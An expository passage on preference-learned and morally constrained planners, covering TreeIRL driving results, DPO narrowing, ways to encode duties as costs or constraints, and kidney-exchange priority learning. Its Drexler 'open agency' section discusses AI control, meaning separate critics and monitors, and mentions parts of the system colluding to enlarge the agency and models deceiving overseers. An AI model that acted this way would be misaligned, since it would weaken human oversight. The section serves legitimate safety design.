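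The researchers trained the scorer on 1,360 hours of expert driving with the maximum entropy method, treating each moment as a choice among the 100 candidate trajectories. The driver's actual trajectory was usually not among them, so the researchers used the closest candidate instead.

The TreeIRL paper compares TreeIRL with three other planners. One used the same tree search but took its top plan. DriveIRL used the same type of learned scorer with a standard list of candidates, and DriveIRL-Safe first removed those that looked likely to cause a collision. In 134 simulations where another car cut in sharply, the collision rates were 31 per cent for tree search alone, 34 for DriveIRL, 16 for DriveIRL-Safe and 19 for TreeIRL. All four then drove on public roads in Las Vegas with a safety driver.

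| Planner | Miles driven | Miles per safety takeover | Miles per report of driving too slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search alone | 115.8 | 7.7 | None in 115.8 |
| DriveIRL | 64.3 | 1.4 | 5.9 |
| DriveIRL-Safe | 87.9 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| TreeIRL | 268.4 | 17.9 | 134.2 |

DriveIRL's standard list included few of the plans that suited a given moment. Removing dangerous plans from the list improved safety but sometimes left the scorer with only overcautious or abrupt ones. The tree search provided many reasonable plans, and the learned cost picked the one most like human driving.

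Tomov and colleagues describe TreeIRL as nearly a hundred times safer than DriveIRL. That figure matches their results for one kind of failure, following the car ahead too closely. Across all safety takeovers, the factor in their table is about 12. The safety drivers used their own judgement about when to take over, and later simulations showed that many of the takeovers weren't needed to prevent a collision.

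TreeIRL has two cost functions. Engineers wrote the first, which guides the tree search (its weights include 10 for collisions and 0.05 for jerky movement). The second is learned and is applied only to plans that scored well under the first. If the hand-written weights never lead the search to a plan that drivers would like, the learned cost function can't select it.

### Training the generator on preferences

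Engineers can train the generator itself to propose plans that people like, instead of leaving preferences to the scorer. One way is to learn a scorer from comparisons, have the generator produce a batch of plans, and train it to make those with above-average scores more likely. Another is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the generator on the comparisons without a separate scorer. DPO uses the Bradley–Terry model, but replaces each plan's utility with the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the generator now gives the plan and the probability it gave before training.

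Both methods usually include a term that keeps the generator close to its original version. In theory, the best balance gives

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(−s × cost)

where s sets how strongly training favours low costs. For a generator that originally proposes the van's four routes equally often, with w = 1, the result is:

| Route | Before training | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
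| A | 25% | 13.8% | 4.2% |
| B | 25% | 1.9% | 0.08% |
| C | 25% | 22.7% | 11.4% |
| D | 25% | 61.7% | 84.3% |

This works well until the estate road closes and the dispatcher hires a driver with w = 10, for whom B is now the best route. Before training, 64 draws would almost certainly include B, but the chance falls to 70 per cent at s = 1 and 5 per cent at s = 2.

Researchers have seen the same narrowing in image generators. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey of a widely used reinforcement-learning method, explains that scorers learned from preferences tend to favour certain styles, compositions and colours, so repeated training makes the images more alike. One remedy in the survey increased variety by 13 to 18 per cent without lowering quality. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and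 colleagues, 2025) reports a method that improved both variety and people's preference for the images. The trade-off between the two may therefore be avoidable, although neither paper tested plans.

Volovikova and colleagues deliberately narrowed their set of written plans. Their agent tried the plans, and the plan in each pair with the higher success rate counted as better. They trained the language model on these pairs with DPO, then kept only the plans it ranked highest. This makes sense when the goal is fixed and success is easy to measure, but human preferences are more varied.

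It may be safer to keep the generator broad and apply preferences afterwards. Cercola and colleagues did this with robots that had to choose between two cubes. The program wasn't told that one cube was harder to pick up, but learned this from its successes and failures. Reweighting the generator's plans with a learned scorer worked as well as retraining the generator and used about 388 times less computation. But the original generator must produce meaningfully different plans. When the researchers sampled the robots' movements directly instead of their plans, they mostly got small variations of one plan.

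### Showing people a varied set

When the program doesn't know what somebody wants, it can show them several different plans. The set has to be small because people can't examine hundreds of plans. *Planning with Partial Preference Models* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2011) considers how to choose it.

If nothing is known about the person's preferences, one suggestion is to make the plans as different as possible. The program can measure the difference by comparing the plans' actions, the situations they pass through, or how each action makes later ones possible. This assumes that people are less likely to be indifferent between plans that differ in these ways.

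If the program knows the features but only has a range of likely weights, it can do better. It rates a set by

average, over the likely weights, of the lowest cost in the set

A lower figure means people with different weights are more likely to find a good option. Suppose the estate road is closed, w is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and the screen has room for two routes. A and B differ most in minutes and residential kilometres, but they have the worst average, 13.6. A and C average 13.5, and B and C average 13.1, almost the same as showing all three. Choosing the most varied set is therefore a poor substitute for using what is known about the weights.

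The person's choice is also new data. If the driver picks B over C, the program infers that her w is above 6 and can offer routes that suit her. Nguyen and colleagues suggest starting with equal probabilities for all the weights and using the person's choices to improve them.

The best plan to offer sometimes reveals less about a driver's preferences than other plans would. If the estate road reopens and the screen includes D, almost every driver will pick it, and that choice shows only that their w is above 0.25. The dispatcher might send the van along D and still ask the driver about B and C, in case the road closes again.

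### Drexler's open agencies

Drexler, in *The Open Agency Model*, proposes organizing AI in this way for large projects such as building a factory or developing a drug. Much discussion of AI risk imagines one powerful agent that forms its own goals, makes plans that nobody else can read, and carries them out. An "open agency" divides this work:

- People state a goal, which the generators receive as a prompt.
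- Several generators propose different plans, most of which will be discarded.
- Separate critics compare the plans and help people choose.
- Other systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a budget and a deadline.
- Independent monitors check the results, and people revise the plan.

Drexler argues that separating the roles of generating, judging and carrying out plans makes imperfect systems safer. A generator has no reason to resist a new goal, because a goal is just another prompt. Plans must be readable so that other systems can carry them out, and critics can reject poorly explained ones. The same powerful model could fill several of these roles. Drexler accepts that a single agent is fine for narrow tasks with quick decisions, such as driving. The Open Agency Architecture, for which Turan and colleagues designed their sliders, is a related proposal.

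Drexler wrote this in 2023 and described language models as systems that don't pursue goals. Readers were already asking about AutoGPT, which runs a language model as an agent, and such agents have since become common. The proposal now depends more on engineers choosing to keep the roles separate.

In the comments on Drexler's post, one reader objected that an open agency would be too slow to defend people against a hostile AI, or to do much of the work people want from AI. Another replied that AI critics could do the evaluating, so the system could run in real time. The second reader guessed that this would need 10 to 20 times as much computing power, which might be worthwhile when a company is liable for mistakes. The first reader, who had assumed that people had to approve every decision, accepted the reply. But the system would run faster because people would no longer make most of the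 choices, so the critics' cost functions would have to be right.

Another objection is that a system can go wrong even if each part behaves well. Every part of an agency might benefit from a larger budget, for example, and companies made up of decent people sometimes do harm. The reply was that separate systems would check one another and leave records, and people would stop using any model caught deceiving them. This addresses deception by a single model, but it doesn't explain what would stop every part from favouring plans that enlarge the agency, which can happen without anyone lying.

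Some plans are also too complex for people to check. One reader suggested that using tiny machines to reverse ageing could require terabytes of instructions. The reply was that other AIs would have to do the checking, perhaps by having 10 to 20 of them make their own plans and looking for disagreements. That would catch independent mistakes, but if the systems share a mistake, they will agree on the wrong plan. People also struggle to judge simple plans. Participants in the Planorama study were barely better than chance at picking the more helpful of two.

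Another reader doubted that choosing among proposals gives people much influence. Picking one of K plans conveys at most log₂K bits, which is 6 bits for 64 plans. Even picking from four billion would convey only 32 bits, while a serious proposal contains thousands. The reader suggested having people compare two plans at a time and using each answer to improve the next pair, so that the information adds up. Drexler's design already lets people revise plans as work proceeds, and writing "avoid the school" in the prompt may convey more than choosing among 64 finished routes.

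## Writing moral obligations into the cost function

The van's cost function allows it to pass any number of houses if the detour around them is long enough. That may be reasonable for noise, but some rules don't allow this kind of trade-off. Suppose the van ought to stay out of a street beside a school while children are arriving or leaving. This is an obligation, so the van ought to keep to it even when driving down the street would serve its task better.

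Two roads lead to a customer. The short one saves 3 minutes, but roadworks sometimes close it, and on 2 per cent of trips the van then has to go through the school street. The long road has no such risk. Let T be a plan's minutes and p its chance of breaking the duty. A designer can write the duty in at least five ways:

| Form | Rule for choosing a plan | Road it picks |
|---|---|---|
| Finite penalty | Minimize T + λ × p | Short if λ is below 150 |
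| Infinite penalty or hard constraint | Minimize T among plans with p = 0 | Long |
| Lexical priority | Minimize p, and use T only to break ties | Long |
| Cap on the probability | Minimize T among plans with p ≤ τ | Short if τ is at least 2% |
| Separate moral module | Minimize T among the plans in M(facts) | Depends on the module's rules |

Here λ is the penalty for one breach, in minutes, and τ is the highest acceptable chance of a breach. M(facts) is the set of plans that a separate program permits in the situation.

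### The price of a breach

With a finite penalty λ, the short road's expected penalty is 0.02 × λ, which is less than the 3 minutes it saves whenever λ is below 150. At λ = 100 the planner takes the short road every time, so in 10,000 trips the van enters the school street about 200 times and saves 500 hours of driving, or about 2.5 hours per breach.

A higher penalty λ lowers the risk the planner will accept, but not to zero. The planner will accept a plan that saves 3 minutes if its risk p is below 3/λ, which is 0.03 per cent at λ = 10,000. If a traffic jam adds an hour to the long road, the planner will accept a risk of up to about 0.6 per cent at the same λ. People want this trade-off for some duties, and governments put a price on small risks of death in the same way. But somebody has to choose λ or learn it from people's moral judgements.

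### A ban on any risk

A hard constraint rules out the short road however much time it saves. But the long road isn't perfectly safe either, because a burst water main could force the van to turn off it. Even if the chance of that is one in a million, the constraint rules out the long road too, and no route to the customer remains. An infinite penalty instead gives both roads the same cost as driving straight through the school street, because one-millionth of infinity is still infinity. The van could stay at the depot, unless it also has a duty to deliver its cargo, such as medicine.

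*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) describes a solution for absolute duties, which is to ignore sufficiently small chances of breaking them. If the van ignores chances below one in 100,000, the long road becomes acceptable again but the short road doesn't. In effect, this replaces the ban with a very low cap on risk.

Lexical priority always selects a plan, but it would accept a two-hour detour to cut the risk from 1 in a million to 0.9 in a million. Estimated probabilities are rarely exactly equal, so the minutes would hardly ever count. Treating nearly equal risks as ties can make the planner go round in circles. Suppose risks within one percentage point of each other count as equal:

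| Route | Risk | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 14 |
| 2 | 0.8% | 12 |
| 3 | 1.6% | 10 |

Route 2 beats route 1 because it is faster, and route 3 beats route 2 for the same reason. But route 1 beats route 3 because it is safer. The planner can avoid this circle by finding the safest route, keeping every route within one point of it, and picking the fastest of those, which is route 2.

A duty that is meant to guide choices has to cover risks as well as results, because an agent has to choose before it knows the outcome. The van can therefore breach its duty by risking entry into the street, even if it never enters. *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a 1991 example by the philosopher Frank Jackson, in which a doctor has three drugs for a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. One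 of drugs B and C is a perfect cure and the other is fatal, but the doctor can't tell which is which. Drug A is the obvious choice, although the doctor knows that one of the others would turn out better.

All five forms also depend on the planner's predictions. If the map doesn't show the roadworks, the planner calculates that p is zero on the short road. The van will then enter the school street about 200 times in 10,000 trips, even under a total ban.

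### Two acceptable risks that are unacceptable together

Suppose the cap on the risk of a breach is 5 per cent, and the van has two deliveries to make. Taking the short road carries a 3 per cent risk on each delivery, which is below the cap, but the chance of at least one breach across both is 1 − 0.97² = 5.9 per cent. A program that plans one delivery at a time therefore takes both short roads, which a program planning the whole morning would rule out.

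*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson, 2006) raises this problem for theories that absolutely forbid acts such as intentionally killing an innocent person. In its main example, a skier is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot the skier. It is uncertain whether the skier means to kill them. One answer is that shooting is permissible if the skier's guilt is probable enough. But if there are two such skiers, this rule may permit shooting each one and yet forbid shooting both, because each is just probable enough to be guilty while the chance that at least one is innocent is too high.

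Applying the cap to a longer period creates a different problem. If a van makes 10,000 trips a year, a cap of 2 per cent on the chance of any breach that year leaves about two in a million for each trip, which almost bans taking any risk of a breach. The same cap applied to each trip allows about 200 breaches a year. A finite penalty avoids this problem because expected breaches add up across trips, so two trips that are each worth their risk are also worth it together.

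### Whether a duty can be a cost

Some philosophers have tried to show that any duty can be recast as a value placed on outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this "the consequentializing project", after consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome. These philosophers take a theory of duties and rank outcomes so that the act with the best outcome is always, or nearly always, one the theory allows. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* gives the example of an absolute rule against lying, which can be recast as a rule that each person should assign infinite negative value to their own lies.

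If a duty forbids a van from committing a breach even to prevent more breaches by others, the cost function must count only the van's own breaches. Suppose the van can drive into a school street and block five others that are about to drive through. If the cost function adds λ for every breach, whoever commits it, going in costs λ and staying out costs 5λ, so the van goes in. If the duty also forbids the van from entering today to prevent two entries of its own tomorrow, the cost must also depend on when each breach happens.

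Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, objects that consequentialism would have no content if every moral theory could be recast as consequentialist. Brown defines consequentialism precisely and shows that several sorts of theory don't fit the definition. It requires a ranking that is the same for everyone, which excludes a duty about one's own breaches. It also excludes moral dilemmas, in which every available act is wrong. A planner that has only a cost function can't represent such dilemmas either, because any finite list of plans includes one with the lowest cost. Adding a hard constraint makes this possible, because the constraint may rule out every plan.

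A finite λ also cannot represent lexical priority for every probability of a breach. Standard decision theory ranks risky options by their expected value, and it assumes that a gamble between a good and a bad outcome can always be made exactly as good as something in between. With λ = 150, for example, a 2 per cent chance of a breach, with the van otherwise arriving on time, is exactly as bad as arriving 3 minutes late. Under lexical priority no such gamble exists, because any chance of a breach is worse than any delay.

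On a fixed list of plans, though, a large enough λ can give the same order as lexical priority. If the plans' risks differ by at least 0.1 percentage points and their times by at most an hour, any λ above 60,000 is enough. The two forms can rank plans differently only when the planner meets routes with smaller differences in risk or larger differences in time, so a duty written as a cost can pass every test on one map and fail on another.

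### The argument that optimizers cannot respond to norms

In February 2026 a more sweeping objection appeared. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that no system can be governed by norms if maximizing an objective determines everything it does. The main target is language models trained on human ratings. According to Sarma, a system that responds to norms must meet two conditions:

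- It treats some boundaries as impossible to trade for anything else.
- It stops when one of them is threatened, because of an alarm that operates outside its ordinary calculations. A monitor that shares the reasoning it checks can't be relied on to notice when that reasoning fails, and adding a second monitor only creates the need for a third.

Training on a single reward score combines all values into one number. If accuracy is worth 100 points, the system will give it up for 101 points of user satisfaction. The system also always produces an output with the best or nearly the best score, so an output that breaches an obligation is merely one with a low score.

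The first part of this argument describes finite penalties correctly, as the school-street calculation shows. It is much weaker against a hard constraint, which the planner cannot violate however many minutes it would save. Sarma replies that a constraint is external management of the optimizer, and that the optimizer only avoids whatever is on a list. Whether the constraint is external depends on how the system is defined. In the standard formulation of motion planning, it is part of the problem the planner solves. The point about the list is more serious. If a nursery opens in another street, the van will drive past it until somebody adds it to the map, whereas a driver who understood the reason for the rule would slow down without being told.

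When no plan satisfies its constraints, a planner can also stop and report that the problem has no solution instead of returning the least bad plan. This still results from a calculation, so it wouldn't count as Sarma's alarm. But Sarma also holds that no outside observation can conclusively show that such an alarm is present, so no test could show that a machine had met the condition.

Sarma's objection to lexical priority is that the planner must at some point stop improving the higher aim and turn to the lower one, and that this point reveals how much of one it will trade for the other. This is true when nearly equal risks count as ties. In the table of three routes, for example, the planner accepted an extra 0.8 per cent risk to save two minutes. A strict order has no such point but is too rigid to be practical.

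Sarma also considers a design with a separate moral module, described in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026). Sarma takes the need for this module as confirmation that the optimizer can't respond to norms by itself, but leaves open whether a system that combines an optimizer with other components could qualify. The argument is therefore a good reason not to rely on a penalty alone, but it doesn't show that a planner with constraints will break its rules.

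### Constraints and tolerances in working planners

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, built planners that keep the task and the duties apart. One of their reasons is that a small change to a reward function can have large and unpredictable effects on behaviour. Their program looks for the policy that does the task best among those that satisfy a moral rule. They tried three kinds of rule, each a simplified version of an ethical theory:

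- The car must have no chance of entering a forbidden state (divine command theory).
- Neglecting a duty incurs a penalty, and the expected total must not exceed a tolerance (prima facie duties, which can conflict).
- The car may take only actions that a moral exemplar took in the same situation (virtue ethics).

The method uses μ(s, a), the expected number of times that the policy takes action a in state s, with later times counting for less. For the second kind of rule, the constraint is

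sum over s and a of μ(s, a) × expected penalty after taking a in s ≤ τ

All three rules are linear in μ, so standard linear programming can find the best policy.

A simulated car made three trips across a city with light or heavy pedestrian traffic. The researchers measured the "price of morality", which is how much worse the car did at its task than a car with no moral rules. Forbidding the car to speed made it do 15–20 per cent worse. Also forbidding normal speed in heavy pedestrian traffic raised this to 21–28 per cent. Under the rule about duties, raising the tolerance from 3 to 9 lowered the "price of morality" from 16–24 per cent to 7–19 per cent. Copying exemplars who avoided highways and places with many students made the car do 30–94 per cent worse, depending on the trip.

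The researchers then asked seven experts in planning and robotics to program a car that would, on average, break a speed rule at most once per trip and never speed among heavy pedestrian traffic. Each expert did this once by changing the reward function and once by defining duties and a tolerance. Most of the cars with modified rewards either broke the rule too often or drove more slowly than necessary. All the cars with a tolerance met the requirements, and the experts took an average of 24 minutes to program them, compared with 45 for the modified rewards. However, the requirement was a limit on expected breaches, which the second method takes directly as an input. Those cars also all broke the rule exactly once on average, the most they were allowed, because a planner that gains by breaking a rule will use up whatever tolerance it has.

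*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) puts the limit on a probability instead. A typical requirement is that the agent must have at least a 0.85 probability of avoiding a hazard until it reaches its goal. The program starts from a policy that meets the requirement. In each state, it discards the actions that would make success too unlikely and picks the remaining action that is best for the task. It repeats this until the policy stops changing.

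The researchers tested the program on two tiny problems, with four and six states. In the smaller one, it found the best permitted policy for both requirements tested. In the larger one, it got stuck on a worse policy, so they made it sometimes pick an action at random. It then found the best policy for the requirement about avoiding a hazard in at most 42 of 100 runs.

They also offer a proof that every policy along the way meets the requirement, but it seems to overlook loops. Suppose the policy sends the van from junction 1 straight to the customer, and from junction 2 back to junction 1. The program considers sending the van from junction 1 to junction 2 instead. This passes the check, because under the old policy a van at junction 2 still reaches the customer. After the change, the van drives back and forth between the junctions forever. Checking the whole policy again after each change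 would catch this.

### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

These planners check which states a plan leads to or how likely they are. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, also consider why the harm occurs. One of their tests is based on the principle of double effect, an old idea in moral philosophy. A plan passes if it meets five conditions:

1. No action in it is bad in itself.
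2. The goal includes something morally good.
3. The goal includes nothing morally bad.
4. No harm is a means to the goal.
5. The good in the final state outweighs the bad.

To test the fourth condition, the program removes the harm from the plan's effects and checks whether the plan still works. Suppose the van blocks the school gate while the driver unloads. The parcel would still arrive if the gate were not blocked, so the harm is a side effect. If the driver had instead blocked the gate to hold back traffic while turning round, the van would be stuck without the blockage, so the harm would be a means.

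The researchers applied the test to two versions of the trolley problem, where a runaway tram is about to kill five people. Diverting the tram onto a track where it will kill one person passes the test, because the five would still be saved if that person survived. Pushing a large man off a bridge to stop the tram fails, both because his death is the means of saving the five and because the researchers class pushing as bad in itself.

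Under a strict reading, the second condition also rules out every plan with a morally neutral goal, such as harmlessly delivering a pair of socks. To allow such plans, the designer would have to give ordinary tasks some moral value.

Checking the fourth condition can take a lot of computation. If a lamp and a candle both light a room, the room stays lit when either one is removed, so the program has to try removing both. With 20 occurrences of a harmful effect, there are about a million combinations. Lindner and colleagues proved that the double-effect test is co-NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Checking for actions that are bad in themselves takes time proportional to the plan's length. Checking that no other plan has a better result, as utilitarianism requires, is PSPACE-complete, which researchers believe is harder still. *Bounded Morality*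 (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) interprets ethical theories as efficient strategies for agents with limited time and information. These differences fit that view, since simple prohibitions are the quickest to check.

### When duties conflict

Suppose a child has collapsed in the school street and the van is carrying a defibrillator. If staying out of the street and helping the child are both hard constraints, no plan satisfies both. Svegliato and colleagues call such a system "unrealizable" and leave the developer to reconsider the rules. Under their rule about duties, the program adds up the penalties, so it breaks the duty with the smaller penalty. Makarova and Abbas set conflicts aside. Lindner and colleagues show that a rule modelled on Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids both causing harm and failing to prevent it, permits no plan in either trolley problem.

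Other researchers rank the duties. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, simulated a robot that delivers parcels across a narrow bridge. People sometimes fall into the water, and the robot may knock others in as it crosses. Its moral module contains rules that lead from facts to obligations:

person in the water → rescue them

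person on the bridge → don't push them in

When both rules apply and the robot can't obey both, a priority order determines which one it follows. A "moral judge" corrects the robot after a mistake by telling it which fact it should have acted on, and the robot adds a rule or changes the order. Dargasz reports that the robot learned its obligations this way and acted on them in initial tests, which also revealed limitations. The judge was a program with fixed rules, so the tests don't show how the robot would learn from people who disagree or change their minds.

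The order of the obligations matters a great deal. A robot that ranks rescue first may push someone off a bridge to reach a drowning person, which Dargasz considers arguably justifiable. The double-effect test would reject the push if the designer classed pushing as bad in itself, as Lindner and colleagues did in the case of the man on the bridge.

GRACE uses the same kind of rules, but its moral module permits types of action and leaves the details to the original AI system. A third component, the guard, blocks any action that doesn't belong to a permitted type. Jahn and colleagues illustrate GRACE with an imaginary AI therapist. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The therapist does nothing because it has a rule to protect private information. A human adviser corrects it, and it learns that reporting a foreseeable risk of harm takes priority over privacy.

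The patient then adds, "please do not intervene". The therapist also has a rule to follow patients' wishes, and nobody has ranked it against the duty to report. The moral module therefore permits either action, and the original AI system chooses. If it decides to call, the guard checks that the number belongs to an emergency service. This leaves the hardest decision in the example to the system built to pursue the task, which GRACE is meant to contain. A designer could instead send unranked conflicts to a person, though in this case there might not be time. Jahn and colleagues mention two early implementations and say that a full evaluation is still to come.

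In September 2026, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, tested what happens when a duty conflicts with an assigned task. A simulated rescue vehicle had orders to save one of five victims before a deadline. It could carry two people, and it ought to stay out of hazard zones. The researchers ran five versions on the same 1,000 maps. The most elaborate, called "dutiful", makes a detour to help another victim only if

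the detour is allowed, and the assigned rescue can still succeed, and utility rises

These are the results when driving through a hazard took no extra time:

| Agent | Avoids hazards | Helps others on the way | Protects its assignment | Saved the assigned victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | No | 100% |
| Utilitarian | No | Yes | No | 63.3% |
| Deontic | Yes | No | No | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | Yes | No | 50.7% |
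| Dutiful | Yes | Yes | Yes | 81.1% |

The dutiful agent saved 1.54 people per mission on average, compared with 1.36 for the utilitarian-deontic agent, so protecting its assignment didn't reduce the total. The researchers attribute the difference to the check on the assigned rescue. But the dutiful agent could make only one extra rescue per mission, a limit the other agent didn't have, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the check and the limit.

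The deontic agent differed from the amoral one only in obeying the ban on entering hazards. It failed to save the assigned victim in 19 per cent of missions, while the amoral agent always succeeded. When each step into a hazard took five extra units of time, the deontic agent did better, saving the victim in 81.3 per cent of missions compared with 72.6 per cent for the amoral agent, because obeying the ban also helped it avoid delays.

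The utilitarian agent's poor results are weak evidence against utilitarianism, because the agent calculates utility right after it picks up the extra victim, before the delay has killed the assigned one. A planner that scored the whole mission would count that death as a 100-point penalty and might reject the detour even without a separate duty to its assignment.

### After a duty has been broken

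Suppose a diversion has already forced the van into the school street. It now ought to drive at walking pace, leave by the nearest exit and tell the dispatcher. Philosophers call these contrary-to-duty obligations, because they arise only once someone has failed in another duty. Most of the five forms give the wrong guidance here, since p is now 1 for every plan:

| Form | What the planner does once the van is in the street |
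|---|---|
| Finite penalty for entering | Picks the fastest way on, because every plan includes the same penalty |
| Finite penalty for each metre | Leaves early if the remaining metres would cost more than the detour |
| Infinite penalty | Finds that all plans tie |
| Hard constraint or cap | Finds no acceptable plan |
| Lexical priority | Finds that all plans tie on the duty, so it picks the fastest |
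| Separate moral module | Follows a rule for this situation, if it has one |

The working systems have similar gaps. In Svegliato and colleagues' planner, a policy that obeys the ban on forbidden states never reaches them, so the program never works out what the car should do in one. Makarova and Abbas's program allows every action once its requirement can no longer be met. The dutiful agent's rule, read literally, would instead forbid every detour after the assigned victim has died, because none leaves that rescue possible. The agent would therefore refuse to help anyone else.

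Lindner and colleagues judge harm by the final state, so a plan that causes harm and later repairs it can still pass their test. They suggest that a designer who objects to this can add a fact that becomes true when the harm happens and stays true. For the van, that fact could be "has entered the school street". Once it is true, rules can require a low speed and a report to the dispatcher. Dargasz's robot needs no such record for its most important duty, rescuing people in the water, because that duty applies whether they fell in or the robot pushed them.

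## Learning moral priorities from people's judgements

Someone has to set the penalty for entering the school street. We could use the choice formula to fit the penalty to drivers' behaviour, as we did for w, but people often behave differently from how they think they should.

Suppose a kilometre of street has a limit of 30 km/h. It takes 2 minutes at that speed and 1.5 minutes at 40. If speeding has an extra cost of s minutes and β is 1, the formula gives

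P(40 km/h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(0.5 − s)))

If 80 of 100 drivers go at 40, s is −0.89, as if they would accept a delay for the pleasure of speeding. If the dispatcher asks the same people how fast the van should go, and 80 answer 30, s is +1.89. A planner speeds if s is below 0.5, so it will speed with the first value and keep to the limit with the second.

The first value is descriptive because it summarizes what people do, while the second summarizes normative judgements, or opinions about what ought to be done. The wording of the question therefore matters. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants which patient should receive a donated kidney, not which one they would give it to.

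### Inferring a rule from behaviour

People keep some rules, and their behaviour can reveal them. In *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) infer hard constraints without knowing the person's exact cost function. They use the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which account for limits on a person's choices.

The program looks for forbidden regions and weights that together explain every demonstration. To check a particular place, it treats the place as allowed and searches for regions and weights that still explain the demonstrations. If there are none, the place must be forbidden. If the demonstrations can be explained either way, the program marks the place as uncertain. In tests with a seven-jointed robot arm and a small drone, the method outperformed earlier ways of learning constraints.

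People's choices can't fully distinguish a ban from a large penalty. If every driver makes a 3-minute detour around the school street, they may be obeying an absolute rule, or they may consider entering the street worse than a 3-minute delay. A 20-minute detour would raise the lower limit on the penalty from 3 to 20 minutes but still wouldn't prove that the rule is absolute.

The method also assumes that demonstrations obey all the constraints. If even one driver goes 40, the program will therefore treat 40 as allowed. It can find rules that everyone follows, but finding rules that people believe in and often break requires asking people about them.

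### The kidney-exchange study

The best-documented attempt to learn moral priorities from people's judgements concerns kidney exchanges. Some patients have a friend or relative who is willing to give them a kidney but is medically incompatible. In an exchange, two or more such patient-donor pairs swap donors. A program decides who swaps with whom, and it often finds several solutions that give the same number of transplants. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a kidney exchange algorithm to align with human values*, used people's moral judgements to choose among these solutions.

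The researchers first asked 100 people recruited online to name four attributes of patients that ought to affect priority and four that ought not. Age was named 80 times as something that ought to count and 10 times as something that ought not, though the instructions had mentioned it as an example, which probably raised its total. The figures were 53 and 5 for health-related behaviour, such as drinking, and 44 and 9 for general health. Having dependants came fourth, with 18 and 5, and the researchers kept only the top three.

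They turned these into eight patient profiles. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and was otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Another 289 people each compared all 28 possible pairs, which gave 8,092 choices. The researchers then fitted Bradley–Terry scores twice, once giving each profile its own score and once building the scores from the three attributes.

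| Patient | Chosen | Separate score | Score from attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, light drinker, healthy | 94.0% | 1 | 1 |
| 30, light drinker, cancer | 76.8% | 0.236 | 0.291 |
| 30, heavy drinker, healthy | 63.2% | 0.103 | 0.132 |
| 70, light drinker, healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 | 0.089 |
| 30, heavy drinker, cancer | 43.5% | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| 70, light drinker, cancer | 36.3% | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| 70, heavy drinker, healthy | 23.6% | 0.011 | 0.012 |
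| 70, heavy drinker, cancer | 6.4% | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The last column corrects what appears to be a labelling error. In the published table, the scores from attributes rank the healthy heavy drinker above the light drinker with cancer, which makes the two methods seem to disagree. In this kind of model, the score for someone with two disadvantages is the product of the scores for each. Here that product is 0.132 × 0.291 = 0.038, which the published table lists beside the wrong patient. When the column is listed in order of profile number, all the products are correct and both methods rank all eight patients identically.

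Taking logarithms turns the scores into a cost function like the van's:

cost = 2.42 × (aged 70) + 2.03 × (heavy drinker) + 1.23 × (cancer)

### Using the scores only to break ties

The survey never asked whether one favoured patient should come before two others, so the researchers did not let the scores decide that. Their program works in two stages. Let x be 1 for each swap that goes ahead and 0 for each that doesn't:

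1. Maximize the sum of (patients in the swap × x), and call the result Q.
2. Maximize the sum of (total score of the patients in the swap × x), while still giving at least Q patients a kidney.

In both stages, each pair can take part in only one swap. The number of transplants thus has lexical priority over the scores.

The researchers simulated five years of daily matching 20 times. The program matched about 61.7 per cent of pairs with or without the scores, but with them it matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Almost all of the change affected pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. The other pairs usually found a match anyway.

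The researchers also replaced the scores with 1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on, in the same order, and the results hardly changed. The two sets of scores can still lead to different choices. Suppose the program must choose between saving the top and bottom patients in the table and saving two 30-year-old light drinkers with cancer. The original scores favour the first pair, by 1.003 to 0.472, and the evenly spaced ones favour the second, by 1.998 to 1.993. Such conflicts evidently had little effect in the simulations, which suggests that the order of the scores is enough for breaking ties. But when a planner weighs a duty against minutes, the size of the penalty matters.

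### When people disagree

A single set of scores always favours the light drinker over an otherwise identical heavy drinker, but some participants chose the heavy drinker. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) used the same answers to estimate how the weights vary across the population. Whenever a new pair joins the exchange, the program draws a set of weights at random from this distribution and uses it to score the patients who could receive a kidney from that pair's donor. The program still prioritises the number of transplants over these scores.

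In 50 simulated runs, the typical recipient ranked 3.24 out of 8 (where 1 is best) by the weights drawn, compared with 3.66 with a single set of scores and 4.06 with no scores. All three versions matched about 62 per cent of patients. The comparison of ranks favours the new method because it judges each match by the weights the new program used to choose it. Perhaps more importantly, patients with unpopular profiles did better than they did with the single set of scores. The program in effect picks a moral view at random, so a minority view sometimes prevails. But the draw can also lead the program to treat two similar patients differently.

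### When people would rather not choose

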